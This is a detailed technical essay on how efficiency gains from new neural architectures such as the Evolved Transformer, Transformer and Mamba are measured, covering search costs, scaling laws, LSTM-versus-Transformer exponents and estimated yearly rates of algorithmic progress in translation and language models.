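The Evolved Transformer's BLEU advantage over the original Transformer shrinks as the models grow, but its saving in parameters does not. It needs 22 per cent fewer parameters than the original to reach 27.7 BLEU, and 38 per cent fewer to match the largest Transformer's 28.8.

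Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, converted the second of these savings into compute. The largest Transformer took 1.61 × 10^19 FLOPs, and the Evolved Transformer with 131 million parameters took 1.03 × 10^19 for a slightly better score, an efficiency factor of 1.6. The saving in time was smaller, 1.1-fold on P100s and 1.3-fold on Google's TPU v2 chips, because the new design ran less efficiently. The 1.61 × 10^19 figure, calculated from the measured speed of the chips, is higher than the 9.4 × 10^18 from counting operations for the original big Transformer, partly because So and colleagues used batches about a third larger.

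Choosing a smaller model gives nearly all of the 1.6-fold saving in compute. By the same count of weights as before, the ordinary Transformer with 125 million parameters needs about 59 per cent of the largest one's compute and scores only 0.3 points lower. The new design makes up those 0.3 points.

Even here the tuning was unequal. So and colleagues gave each design the learning-rate schedule that suited it best, but they had also picked the new architecture from thousands of candidates for its performance on English-German. On English-French, which they didn't use in the search, the new architecture still gained 0.6 points at the base size, but only 0.1 at the big size.

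### What the search cost

The factor of 1.6 leaves out the search itself, and estimates of its cost differ enormously. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, write that the Evolved Transformer used "more than 2 million GPU hours" and cost millions of dollars. The number follows from a 2019 estimate by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum. The search ran for 979 million training steps, and they assumed that each step was as expensive as a step of the big Transformer, which took 84 hours on eight GPUs for 300,000 steps:

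8 × 979 million × 84 ÷ 300,000 = 2.2 million GPU-hours

Patterson and colleagues explain that the search used models of the base size and batches an eighth as large, which fit on one GPU. The base Transformer took 12 hours for 100,000 steps:

1 × 979 million × 12 ÷ 100,000 = 117,000 GPU-hours

The earlier estimate was thus 18.7 times too high. On the TPU v2 chips that Google actually used, 300,000 steps took 10 hours, so the search took about 32,600 chip-hours.

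The correction is sound, even though all three creators of the Evolved Transformer are among Patterson's co-authors and so had an interest in a low figure. The 2019 paper gives the number of steps, the single chip per model and the 10 hours, which is enough to reproduce the result. "Millions of dollars" is also too high. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable Transformer Architecture Search* (2021), which describes a rival method, puts the cost of the Evolved Transformer search at up to $150,000, compared with about $1,250 for its own.

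The corrected estimate of the search's compute is still large compared with the saving. Patterson and colleagues put the search at 2.91 × 10^21 FLOPs, or about 180 training runs of the big Transformer. Each training run of the smaller Evolved Transformer saves 5.8 × 10^18 FLOPs, so about 500 runs save as much compute as the search used. A single very large run can also make up for the search. Google used the design for Meena, a chatbot, and Patterson and colleagues estimate that this avoided 15 times the carbon emissions of the search. For a team that wanted only one English-German system, the search would have used far more compute than it saved.

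### Newer recurrent networks

Researchers have since returned to recurrent models, using designs that train in parallel as the Transformer does. In *How Effective are State Space Models for Machine Translation?*, Pitorro, Vasylenko and colleagues (2024) trained several from scratch and compared them with Transformers of about the same size, also trained from scratch (77 to 79 million parameters). The strongest of the recurrent models was Mamba, which carries a running state through the sentence and learns what to keep in it.

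Mamba scored 27.5 BLEU from German to English, and a Transformer of the original type scored 27.4. Mamba's lead was larger on COMET, at 80.2 against 78.6. The Transformer led from Romanian to English, where there was about a seventh as much training data, with 29.2 BLEU against 27.0. RetNet, another recurrent design, was well behind on both tasks. Replacing two of Mamba's layers with attention gave the best COMET score in three of the four translation directions.

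One reason for caution is that the retrained Transformer scored only 22.3 BLEU on English-to-German translation, five points below the base Transformer of 2017. Differences in scoring can explain only part of the gap, so both the old and new systems may have been undertrained.

*MesaNet* (2025) reports less favourable results for recurrent models. It compares general language models that were all trained on 50 billion tokens and then asked to translate after seeing up to 50 examples. Every recurrent model scored below the Transformer, especially at a billion parameters. However, the models had no dedicated translation training, and their scores were very low. Hawk, a recurrent model with a billion parameters, never scored above 9 BLEU.

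Pitorro and colleagues matched the number of parameters, and the *MesaNet* team matched the amount of training text. Neither is the same as matching compute, so these scores can't be turned into efficiency factors.

### How retraining biases the factor

Retraining an old method with modern techniques usually lowers the factor, because the old architecture either reaches its original score with less compute or reaches a higher score that the new one must match. The lower factor is appropriate for measuring what the new architecture contributed, but it understates total progress since the old system came out, because the better techniques are part of that progress.

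The effect can be large even for the same architecture. Vaswani and colleagues' base Transformer scored 38.1 on English-French, and So and colleagues' version scored 40.0, but So and colleagues also trained theirs on about eight times as many tokens. Improving a baseline this way can raise the factor, because the extra compute goes into the numerator, while the newer system may need only a little more compute to match the higher score.

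Using new models without retuning them also lowers the factor, since their creators rarely tune them to reach an old, easy score. Hernandez and Brown mostly used standard versions of newer image classifiers with the suggested settings. To check those settings, they tried nine combinations of learning rate and decay on one network, and the suggested ones performed best. A check on one network is weak evidence that the settings suit the others, given how much the learning-rate schedule alone had changed their results.

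Tuning the old method too little raises the measured efficiency factor. In Chen and colleagues' results, the base Transformer and ConvS2S have nearly equal English-French scores, and ConvS2S used 7.6 times as many operations. But ConvS2S trained so slowly that the team did not tune it any further on English-French, and some of the 7.6-fold difference may come from that.

A better test of the 61-fold figure would train Seq2Seq on the 36 million sentence pairs with word fragments, Adam and label smoothing, and compare it with a Transformer whose size and training schedule were chosen to reach the same score. This would not take much compute, since training one of the original Seq2Seq networks took less than a quarter of the operations used to train the big Transformer.

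## Whether the saving depends on scale

Even a carefully matched retraining of Seq2Seq and the Transformer would measure the efficiency factor at only one amount of compute. The factor might differ for a run a hundred times larger, depending on how quickly each method improves as its compute grows.

### Power laws and the efficiency factor

Researchers usually study this with the loss instead of BLEU. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct next token, averaged over a text, so lower is better. For many neural networks it follows a power law in training compute C:

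L = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains at any scale because a sentence usually has more than one good translation. The rest, the reducible loss, is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. The line's height depends on A, and its steepness is the exponent α. Such a scaling curve differs from a learning curve in that each point is a separate model, ideally of the best size for its compute.

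Suppose that an older method has the constants A₁ and α₁, a newer one has A₂ and α₂, and both have the same L∞. If the newer method reaches some loss with compute C, the older method reaches it with:

C_old = (A₁ ÷ A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁)

Dividing by C gives the efficiency factor:

efficiency factor = (A₁ ÷ A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the factor is the same at every scale. Otherwise, the factor grows with compute if the newer method has the larger exponent and shrinks if it has the smaller one.

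For example, suppose the older method's reducible loss is C^(−0.10), where C is compute in units of 10^18 FLOPs. One newer method has a reducible loss of 0.8 × C^(−0.10), and another has 0.8 × C^(−0.125).

| Newer method's compute (FLOPs) | Factor if its exponent is 0.10 | Factor if its exponent is 0.125 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 9.3 | 2.9 |
| 10^18 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| 10^20 | 9.3 | 29 |
| 10^22 | 9.3 | 93 |

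At 10^18 FLOPs, the two newer methods perform identically, each cutting the reducible loss by 20 per cent and the compute needed by a factor of 9.3. Nobody could tell from that one comparison which column applies to a larger run. Below about 10^14 FLOPs, the steeper method performs worse than the old one, so a team that tested it only on tiny models would have rejected it.

### Scaling laws for translation

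In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu fitted some of the first such curves for translation. They trained recurrent networks with attention on growing shares of a German-English corpus of 4.5 million sentence pairs. When they chose the best model size for each amount of data, the error rate fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.128. Across their four fields, which also included speech and images, they found that better architectures lowered the error but did not change the exponent, although they tested only one architecture for translation.

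Gordon, Duh and Kaplan (2021), in *Data and Parameter Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, varied both data and model size. They trained Transformers with 393,000 to 56 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on random subsets of three corpora, from about 40,000 lines of text to 50 million. One formula fitted the losses well:

L = [(N_C ÷ N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_C ÷ D]^α_D

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of data, and the other four symbols are constants fitted to each language pair.

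| Translation into English from | Sentence pairs (millions) | Parameter exponent α_N | Data exponent α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.1 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| German | 28.3 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Chinese | 35.9 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 7 to 9 per cent if data is plentiful, and doubling the data lowers it by about 22 to 26 per cent if the model is large enough. When Gordon and colleagues refitted the formula to only 3 to 6 per cent of the data, the exponents changed by at most 0.026, so small experiments predicted the larger ones well. The pattern broke down below about 40,000 lines of data, where the loss levelled off, but a smaller vocabulary restored the pattern.

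They did not fit the loss to compute, but their formula implies a compute exponent if a model goes through its data once, which makes compute proportional to N × D. With the best split between parameters and data, that exponent is α_N × α_D ÷ (α_N + α_D), or between 0.085 and 0.095 for the three language pairs. With an exponent this small, a modest difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. At 0.09, a method that lowers the loss by 10 per cent cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 3.2.

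Google researchers worked with much larger models. Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, used 2.2 billion sentence pairs for English-German and German-English, enough that data would not hold the models back. They varied the encoder and the decoder between 2 and 64 layers, or from roughly 40 million to 1.5 billion parameters each, and trained every model for 500,000 steps. The total number of parameters did not predict the loss, because it mattered where the parameters were. They therefore gave the encoder size N_e and the decoder size N_d separate exponents:

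L = a × (N̄_e ÷ N_e)^p_e × (N̄_d ÷ N_d)^p_d + L∞

N̄_e and N̄_d are the encoder and decoder sizes in a reference model with six layers on each side. The decoder's exponent was larger on every test set, so adding layers to the decoder reduced the loss more than adding them to the encoder. If both sides grow in proportion, the reducible loss falls with the exponent p_e + p_d. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the formula to models in which only one side grew, and it then explained 99.8 per cent of the variation among models in which both sides grew, up to 3 billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2023) adopted the same proportional scheme for models that translate several languages.

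### Where the loss stops predicting BLEU

A fixed BLEU score corresponds to the same loss in both systems only if BLEU depends on the loss in the same way for each. Gordon and colleagues found that BLEU rose exponentially as the loss fell, though the relationship was noisier below 15 BLEU. Changing the vocabulary multiplied BLEU by a constant at any given loss. The loss per token therefore can't replace BLEU when comparing Seq2Seq, which used whole words, with the Transformer, which used word fragments.

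Ghorbani and colleagues found a more serious break between loss and BLEU, which depended on the language the test sentences were originally written in. When sentences had been written in the target language and then translated into the source language, BLEU kept rising as larger models brought the loss down. For sentences written in the source language, where the reference was a human translation, the loss kept falling but BLEU got worse beyond a certain model size. BLEURT, a learned metric, behaved the same way, and the gap between large and mid-sized models persisted throughout training. The team saw no benefit on such text from models larger than a few hundred million parameters.

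About half of the English-French test set is text of this second kind. The big Transformer has 209 million weights by the earlier count, so it is probably too small for the problem to affect the 61-fold and 9-fold figures. The problem may well affect larger systems, though English-French was not among the language pairs tested.

BLEU also depended on the shape of the model. At equal loss, models with enlarged encoders scored higher than models with enlarged decoders. Ghorbani and colleagues tuned the beam search only for the reference model, and they left open whether this explained the difference.

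The studies report different curves. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted BLEU to a power of the loss, while *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that BLEU and COMET grow roughly with the logarithm of the amount of pretraining data. The shape of the curve doesn't matter for an efficiency factor as long as both systems' curves have the same shape.

### Architectures and exponents in translation

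The closest translation study to a test of equal exponents varied the data, not the compute. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, trained three kinds of model with about 300 million parameters each on up to 512 million English-German sentence pairs. One was an ordinary Transformer, one was a Transformer with only a decoder, and one was a hybrid with a Transformer encoder and a decoder made of LSTMs, the type of recurrent network in Seq2Seq and GNMT. They fitted:

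L = a × (1 ÷ D + c)^p

D is the number of sentence pairs in millions, and c reflects the limited capacity of a model of fixed size. A single exponent, p = 0.285, fitted all three architectures. Because they share this exponent, the ratio of the data that two architectures need for the same loss is constant, (a₁ ÷ a₂)^(1/p), as long as data is the main constraint. The hybrid had a = 2.011 and the ordinary Transformer had a = 1.969, so the hybrid needed only about 8 per cent more data.

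That ratio changes once the models approach their capacity. The hybrid's c is 0.078 and the Transformer's is 0.057, so the hybrid needs about 1.2 times as much data as the Transformer to reach a loss of 1.5, but more than 4 times as much to reach 1.0. A larger hybrid would reach a lower loss before the ratio changed, but it would use more compute per sentence. The saving in compute can therefore vary even when the exponents in data are equal.

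The hybrid is also a weak test of recurrence because it keeps the Transformer encoder, which gave the Transformer its advantage in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Bansal and colleagues say they do not know whether the exponent would hold for very different architectures.

Back-translation did change the exponent. In this method, a reverse model translates target-language text into artificial source sentences. Models trained on the resulting pairs had an exponent of just under 0.20, compared with 0.271 for human-made pairs, and larger reverse models did not raise it. Filtering out bad sentence pairs, or adding random errors to good ones, barely changed the exponent. So a saving from filtered data would be fairly steady while data is scarce, but the value of back-translated pairs relative to human-made ones would fall as the corpus grew.

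The fitted curve also depends on the fitting method. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (2022) compares four methods by fitting results on up to 256 million sentence pairs and predicting the loss at 512 million. For a model with a Transformer encoder and an LSTM decoder, the typical error ranged from 0.012 to 0.19 depending on the method, even though the prediction only doubled the data. In *Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task*, Caillaut, Qader and colleagues (2024) trained six models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Their fitted law predicted the loss poorly for models that were too large or for a different mix of text.

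A comparison of two Transformers at five sizes by So and colleagues gives weak evidence that the saving depends on scale. The Evolved Transformer's saving in parameters rose from a factor of 1.3 to 1.6 as the models grew, but the curves are so flat at the top that a small scoring error could produce the rise.

### LSTMs and Transformers in language modelling

The strongest evidence for unequal exponents comes from language models, which predict the next token of a text without a source sentence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made such models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain that number by testing individual inventions in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The figures below are from a 2026 revision of their paper.

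The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a model with an older version. They measured how much more compute a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters needed to reach a loss of 5.3 after each replacement. Normalizing a layer's input instead of its output cut compute by a factor of 1.87. Using the AdamW optimizer instead of gradient descent with momentum cut it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44, and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice among common learning-rate schedules changed compute by less than 5 per cent.

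These savings did not multiply. Putting back four older components at once raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects would give 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it may perform worse than it did in the Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Moving from an LSTM to a modern Transformer reduced the compute needed to reach this loss by a factor of 7.9. Including generous estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers brought the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

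They then compared whole scaling curves. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each family. One family of Transformers was modern, and the other, which they called "Retro", had the four older components. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they fitted a power law to the best results from 10^16 FLOPs upwards:

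| Model family | Compute exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM, one layer | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the LSTM's is clearly smaller. A two-layer LSTM did even worse. Each tenfold increase in the modern Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or 2.4, according to the formula for the efficiency factor. The reported advantage rose from 7.9 to 29 as the reducible loss fell from 3.4 to 2.5.

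The figure of 29 seems to rest partly on extrapolation, because the fitted curve has an LSTM reaching 2.5 at about 8 × 10^17 FLOPs, while training the largest LSTM took about 10^17, assuming six FLOPs per parameter per token. The difference in slope, though, is visible within the measured range.

The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identify is a new rule for dividing compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 paper by Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised spending most additional compute on larger models. The "Chinchilla" paper of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute the older rule wastes by assuming that the Chinchilla loss formula is true, without training models to compare the rules. This calculation gives a factor of only about 1.1 at 10^18 FLOPs and 1.2 at 10^20, the range of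 the early translation systems, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023.

Their account of progress up to 2023 combines results of quite different kinds:

| Change | Efficiency factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, reducible loss 3.4 | 7.9 | trained models |
| LSTM to Transformer, compute levels of 2017 | 77 | extrapolated curves |
| LSTM to Transformer under the 2020 rule, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | 352 | extrapolated curves, adjusted by formula |
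| 2020 rule to Chinchilla rule, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs | 3.7 | formula |
| Other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | ablations and other papers |
| Total in 2023 | 3,360 | product of the last three factors |

The Transformer and the new division of compute make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. But 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs is tens of thousands of times more than any run in the experiments used, and nobody trained an LSTM near that scale. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent either way while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOPs fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it, so the finding that they dominate is more robust than the figure of 3,360.

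The LSTMs may also have performed below their potential. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's curve. RNMT+ suggests this is a serious possibility, since it matched the big Transformer on translation once it was trained with the Transformer's techniques. However, Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs.

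Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favoured large runs but suggest that this is because developers expected to have more compute each year and looked for methods that would make good use of it. With fixed compute budgets, they might have found more ways to improve small runs. The growing advantage of large runs would then reflect what researchers were looking for as well as what was possible.

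### Applying the translation factors to larger runs

The published factors come from compute figures between 6.6 × 10^17 FLOPs, the amount the Transformer needed to match Seq2Seq, and 1.4 × 10^20 FLOPs, the total for GNMT. Applying either factor outside this range requires an assumption about scaling exponents, which none of the translation studies above measured for a fully recurrent system and a Transformer side by side. The drop from 61 to 9 does not show that the saving shrinks with compute, because the two factors use different baselines.

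The assumption makes a large difference. The last column below uses the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues found for the LSTM and the Retro Transformer, the closest of their models to the Transformer of 2017:

| Transformer's compute (FLOPs) | Factor over Seq2Seq, equal exponents | Factor over Seq2Seq, language-model exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 × 10^15 | 61 | 13 |
| 6.6 × 10^17 (published) | 61 | 61 |
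| 6.6 × 10^19 | 61 | 280 |
| 6.6 × 10^21 | 61 | 1,300 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the published crossing point is on the learning curve of a single run, not on a scaling curve, and exponents from web text may not hold for translation. The similarity between the 61 for translation and the 77 for language models at 2017 compute levels does not confirm either number, since the 61 includes a factor of five for the ensemble.

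Many estimates of AI progress nevertheless treat the saving as independent of scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the results of many language models on a single capability scale and assume:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Ho and colleagues assume that better methods raise b but not k, so the methods save the same factor of compute at every scale. If k also changes, the saving at 10^25 FLOPs could differ from the saving at 10^21. They call this possibility the most crucial shortcoming of the approach, but they kept k fixed because they had too few frontier models at widely different scales to test whether it changes.

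Ho and colleagues' data neither support nor rule out a change in k. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. They could not explain why the newest generation had the lowest value, when one would expect it to have the highest if newer methods gained more from scale.

A constant efficiency factor is a reasonable approximation for comparing one Transformer with another, but a risky one for comparing a Transformer with Seq2Seq or GNMT at a scale where nobody trained either of them. The Retro and modern Transformers have exponents of 0.089 and 0.093, so a tenfold increase in compute changes the factor between them by only 11 per cent. Given how uncertain the compute counts are, a constant factor is accurate enough for them over several orders of magnitude. Between an LSTM and a Retro Transformer, the same increase in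 compute more than doubles the factor.

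## From one ratio to a yearly rate of progress

An efficiency factor leaves out time. To compare a 61-fold saving over three years with a 9-fold saving over one, researchers usually convert each into a doubling time, the number of months in which efficiency doubles if it grows at a constant rate:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(efficiency factor)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the number of doublings. A factor of 61 is 5.93 doublings. Hernandez and Brown put three years between Seq2Seq and the Transformer, so the doubling time is 36 ÷ 5.93, or about 6 months. A factor of 9 is 3.17 doublings, which over one year gives a doubling time of about 4 months, the figure they list for GNMT.

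They rounded both gaps up to whole years. Seq2Seq came out in September 2014, GNMT in September 2016 and the Transformer in June 2017, so the actual gaps are 33 and 9 months. With those, the doubling times are 5.6 and 2.8 months. The growth can also be written as a yearly factor:

yearly factor = efficiency factor^(12 ÷ months elapsed)

The table applies both formulas to the published factors and to the lowest and highest alternatives from the earlier sections.

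| Baseline | Months to the Transformer | Efficiency factor | Doubling time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, one network (lower bound) | 33 | 12 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Seq2Seq ensemble, as published | 33 | 61 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Seq2Seq ensemble, chip time | 33 | 185 | 4.4 | 6.7 |
| GNMT, incomplete operation count | 9 | 1.5 | 15 | 1.7 |
| GNMT, as published | 9 | 9 | 2.8 | 19 |
| GNMT, highest chip-time figure | 9 | 40 | 1.7 | 137 |

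The Seq2Seq rates are within a factor of three of one another, although the efficiency factors behind them differ fifteenfold. The GNMT rates range from 1.7 to 137 a year. A threefold error in the efficiency factor changes the yearly rate by a factor of 1.5 over the 33 months of the Seq2Seq comparison, but by a factor of 4.3 over the 9 months of the GNMT comparison, because extrapolating 9 months to a full year magnifies the error. The GNMT comparison therefore covers too little time to give a useful yearly rate.

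In two other short comparisons, Hernandez and Brown found an 8-fold saving in compute over about a year for the board game Go, and a 5-fold saving over two months for the video game Dota 2, which works out to a doubling every 25 days. They cautioned that both belong to a different regime, because the periods were short and the gains came mostly from one research group. They did not give the same caution for the GNMT comparison, though it covers less than a year and Google built both systems.

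### Endpoints around a breakthrough

The formula assumes steady growth, and two systems are too few to check that assumption. ConvS2S, the convolutional translation system, came out in May 2017, about five weeks before the Transformer. The big Transformer beat ConvS2S's English-French score with 6.5 times less compute, so the doubling time between them is at most 13 days. That isn't a plausible rate for the whole field. The Transformer was a large step, so any short period that ends with it will give a very short doubling time.

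Choosing a different end date gives a quite different rate. The Evolved Transformer, published in January 2019, needed 1.6 times less compute than the original Transformer on English-German, which corresponds to efficiency doubling every 28 months. Other inventions of that period may have saved more compute, so this figure does not measure progress across the whole field either.

Hernandez and Brown's image classifiers show the same unevenness on a single task. ShuffleNet came out three months after MobileNet and needed 1.9 times less compute to match AlexNet, which implies a doubling time of about three months. The second version of ShuffleNet came out a year after the first and needed only 1.2 times less compute, which implies a doubling time of about four years. Hernandez and Brown estimate a doubling time of 16 months over the whole series.

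The window starts after the Seq2Seq breakthrough, so it leaves out the gain from Seq2Seq itself but includes the full gain from the breakthrough at the end. The choice of tasks also favours high rates. Hernandez and Brown looked for tasks that had attracted heavy investment and where people generally agreed that capabilities had improved a great deal. They expected similar rates on other tasks of that kind, but left open what the rates would be on the rest.

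### Regression over many papers

A less selective method is to collect many systems and fit an equation to all of them, for example:

log₁₀(error) = a − b × log₁₀(compute) − g × year

Here b measures how much the error falls as compute increases, and g measures how much the error falls each year at the same compute. Dividing g by b converts a year's improvement into compute, and the yearly efficiency factor is 10^(g/b).

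Thompson and colleagues fitted this equation to 51 image classifiers and got b = 0.11 and g = 0.04. These values give a 2.3-fold reduction in compute each year, which they round to tenfold every three years. They counted the arithmetic operations in one pass through the network, so the result isn't strictly about training compute.

A regression doesn't require choosing a baseline or a threshold. However, *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that it needs a lot of data, which is seldom available, and that it assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

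There is very little data for translation. Thompson and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv by task and benchmark, extracted the details by hand and checked them against Papers with Code, a site where researchers posted results. They reviewed 1,058 papers across all their fields and found 184 for the 2014 translation benchmark. These contained 33 English-French models, only 9 of which had a count of operations. For 13 models, the papers gave enough detail to calculate what they call the hardware burden, which is the number of chips multiplied by the training time and by each chip's rated 32-bit speed, with no deduction for unused capacity.

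They measure performance as 1 ÷ error. They don't define the error for translation, but it seems to be 100 minus the BLEU score, because they give the best English-French system, which scored 45.6 BLEU, an error of 54.4 per cent. On logarithmic axes, the fitted line has a slope of −0.02 with a standard error of 0.01, and hardware burden explains 52 per cent of the variance. Compute therefore has to grow as the 50th power of performance (1 ÷ 0.02). A 10 per cent improvement in performance, which would raise the BLEU score from 45.6 to 50.5, takes 1.1^50, or about 117 times as much compute.

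The exponent is very uncertain. A slope that rounds to 0.02 is consistent with any exponent between 40 and 67, and projections by Thompson and colleagues imply about 42. Sampling error adds more uncertainty than rounding. The team gives a confidence interval only for images, but the test statistic they report for translation implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 30 to 140. Across that interval, a 10 per cent improvement would require between 17 and 600,000 times the compute.

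An exponent of 50 is also less alarming than it sounds. Around the base Transformer's 38.1 BLEU, it means a gain of about 0.9 points per doubling of compute, a little less than the 1.0 to 1.3 points per doubling between the base and big Transformers. The exponent is so large because the error is measured from a score of 100, which even a human translator is unlikely to reach. The base and big Transformers alone imply an exponent of 32. If the highest attainable score were 50 BLEU and the error were measured from there, they would imply an exponent of 5.

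The English-German data gave no usable slope. Thompson and colleagues had 13 models with a hardware burden there too, but the models had all used similar amounts of computing power, so there was little variation to fit a line to.

The translation regressions don't give a yearly rate for either language pair because they have no term for the date. Newer systems tended to have better methods as well as more compute, and the equation attributes the gains from both to compute. This probably makes the exponent too low. Adding a date term would not fix this, because 13 models are too few to separate the effect of the date from that of compute, which rose over time.

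### Rates in other fields

Hernandez and Brown report that the compute needed to classify images halved every 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 17 months at ResNet-50's. Neither figure quite matches a calculation from the endpoints. At AlexNet's accuracy, a 44-fold saving implies a halving time of 15 months over seven years, or 13 months over the six years in their results table. At ResNet-50's, a 10-fold saving over four years implies 14 months. They may have fitted a trend to the points in between, but they don't describe one.

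Language models have enough published results for a regression. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts with about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, keeps at most three from each paper, and fits the loss to the number of parameters N, the amount of data D and the time t in years:

L = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−γt) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−δt)

The two exponential terms represent better methods, which make each parameter and each word of data go further. Parameter efficiency grows at a rate of γ/α a year and data efficiency at δ/β. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up:

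doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ (γ/α + δ/β)

The preferred version of the equation gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. Pooling the ten versions that best predicted held-out results gives 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The abstract of the later conference version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* still gives 8 months, but its 90 per cent interval is 2 to 22 months, or a yearly factor of 1.5 to 64. A 90 per cent interval should be narrower than a 95 per cent one from the same analysis, so the later abstract reflects considerably more doubt about the estimate.

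A variant of the regression estimates that the Transformer contributed a factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. This helps to show how much a window around a breakthrough can exaggerate the rate of progress. The regression implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold over nine years. Without the Transformer, the gain averages 2.4-fold a year, or about 12-fold over 33 months. If a 33-month window ends with the Transformer, the gain is 12 × 7.2, or about 84-fold, and the doubling time is 5.2 months, compared with 7.5 months over the full nine years.

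The translation figure has also been used as evidence about language models. Gundlach and colleagues write that the 2024 analysis attributes a 60-fold gain to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, but the 2024 analysis itself estimates a 7.2-fold gain. The 60 is apparently Hernandez and Brown's translation figure of 61, which the 2024 paper quotes as an example.

For newer general-purpose models, Ho and colleagues used their capability scale to measure how fast frontier models were improving beyond what their compute would predict. The answer was 0.297 units a year. Averaged over the three Llama generations, capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute, which gives a yearly factor of:

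e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

So the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year. This figure is very sensitive to the choice of Llama generation because the estimate is in the exponent. The first generation gives 5-fold, the second 4-fold and the third 20-fold, and the full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. Following the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable models raises the central estimate to 9-fold.

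| Estimate | Method | Doubling time (months) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Seq2Seq to Transformer | two published systems | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Images, Hernandez and Brown | retrained networks, one threshold | 16 | 1.7 |
| Images, Thompson and colleagues | regression with a date term | 10 | 2.3 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 | regression with a date term | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| General-purpose models, Ho and colleagues | capability scale and Llama models | 4.6 | 6 |

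Translation has one of the faster rates in this table, but that depends on using the ensemble as the baseline. With a single Seq2Seq network instead, the lower bound of 2.5-fold a year would be close to the rates from the two regressions.

### Disputes over the general rate

Published estimates for language models vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author also worked on the 2024 regression, collects estimates with error bars that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, but the author notes that this guess might change from day to day.

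The regression assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that laboratories differ, and that they decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less, the regression will underestimate β, the value of data. The rate of progress in data efficiency is δ/β, so progress will look too fast. If the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, the regression will overestimate β and progress will look too slow.

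Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger, but one comparison suggests that the rate of progress is overstated. In controlled experiments, where the methods stay fixed, β is about 0.37. The 2024 regression estimates it at about 0.04, which would make progress look roughly nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two estimates could differ for many other reasons. In simulations with a true growth rate of 45 per cent a year, a correlation of −0.5 between data and quality of methods produced an estimate of 93 per cent, and a correlation of +0.5 produced 16.5 per cent.

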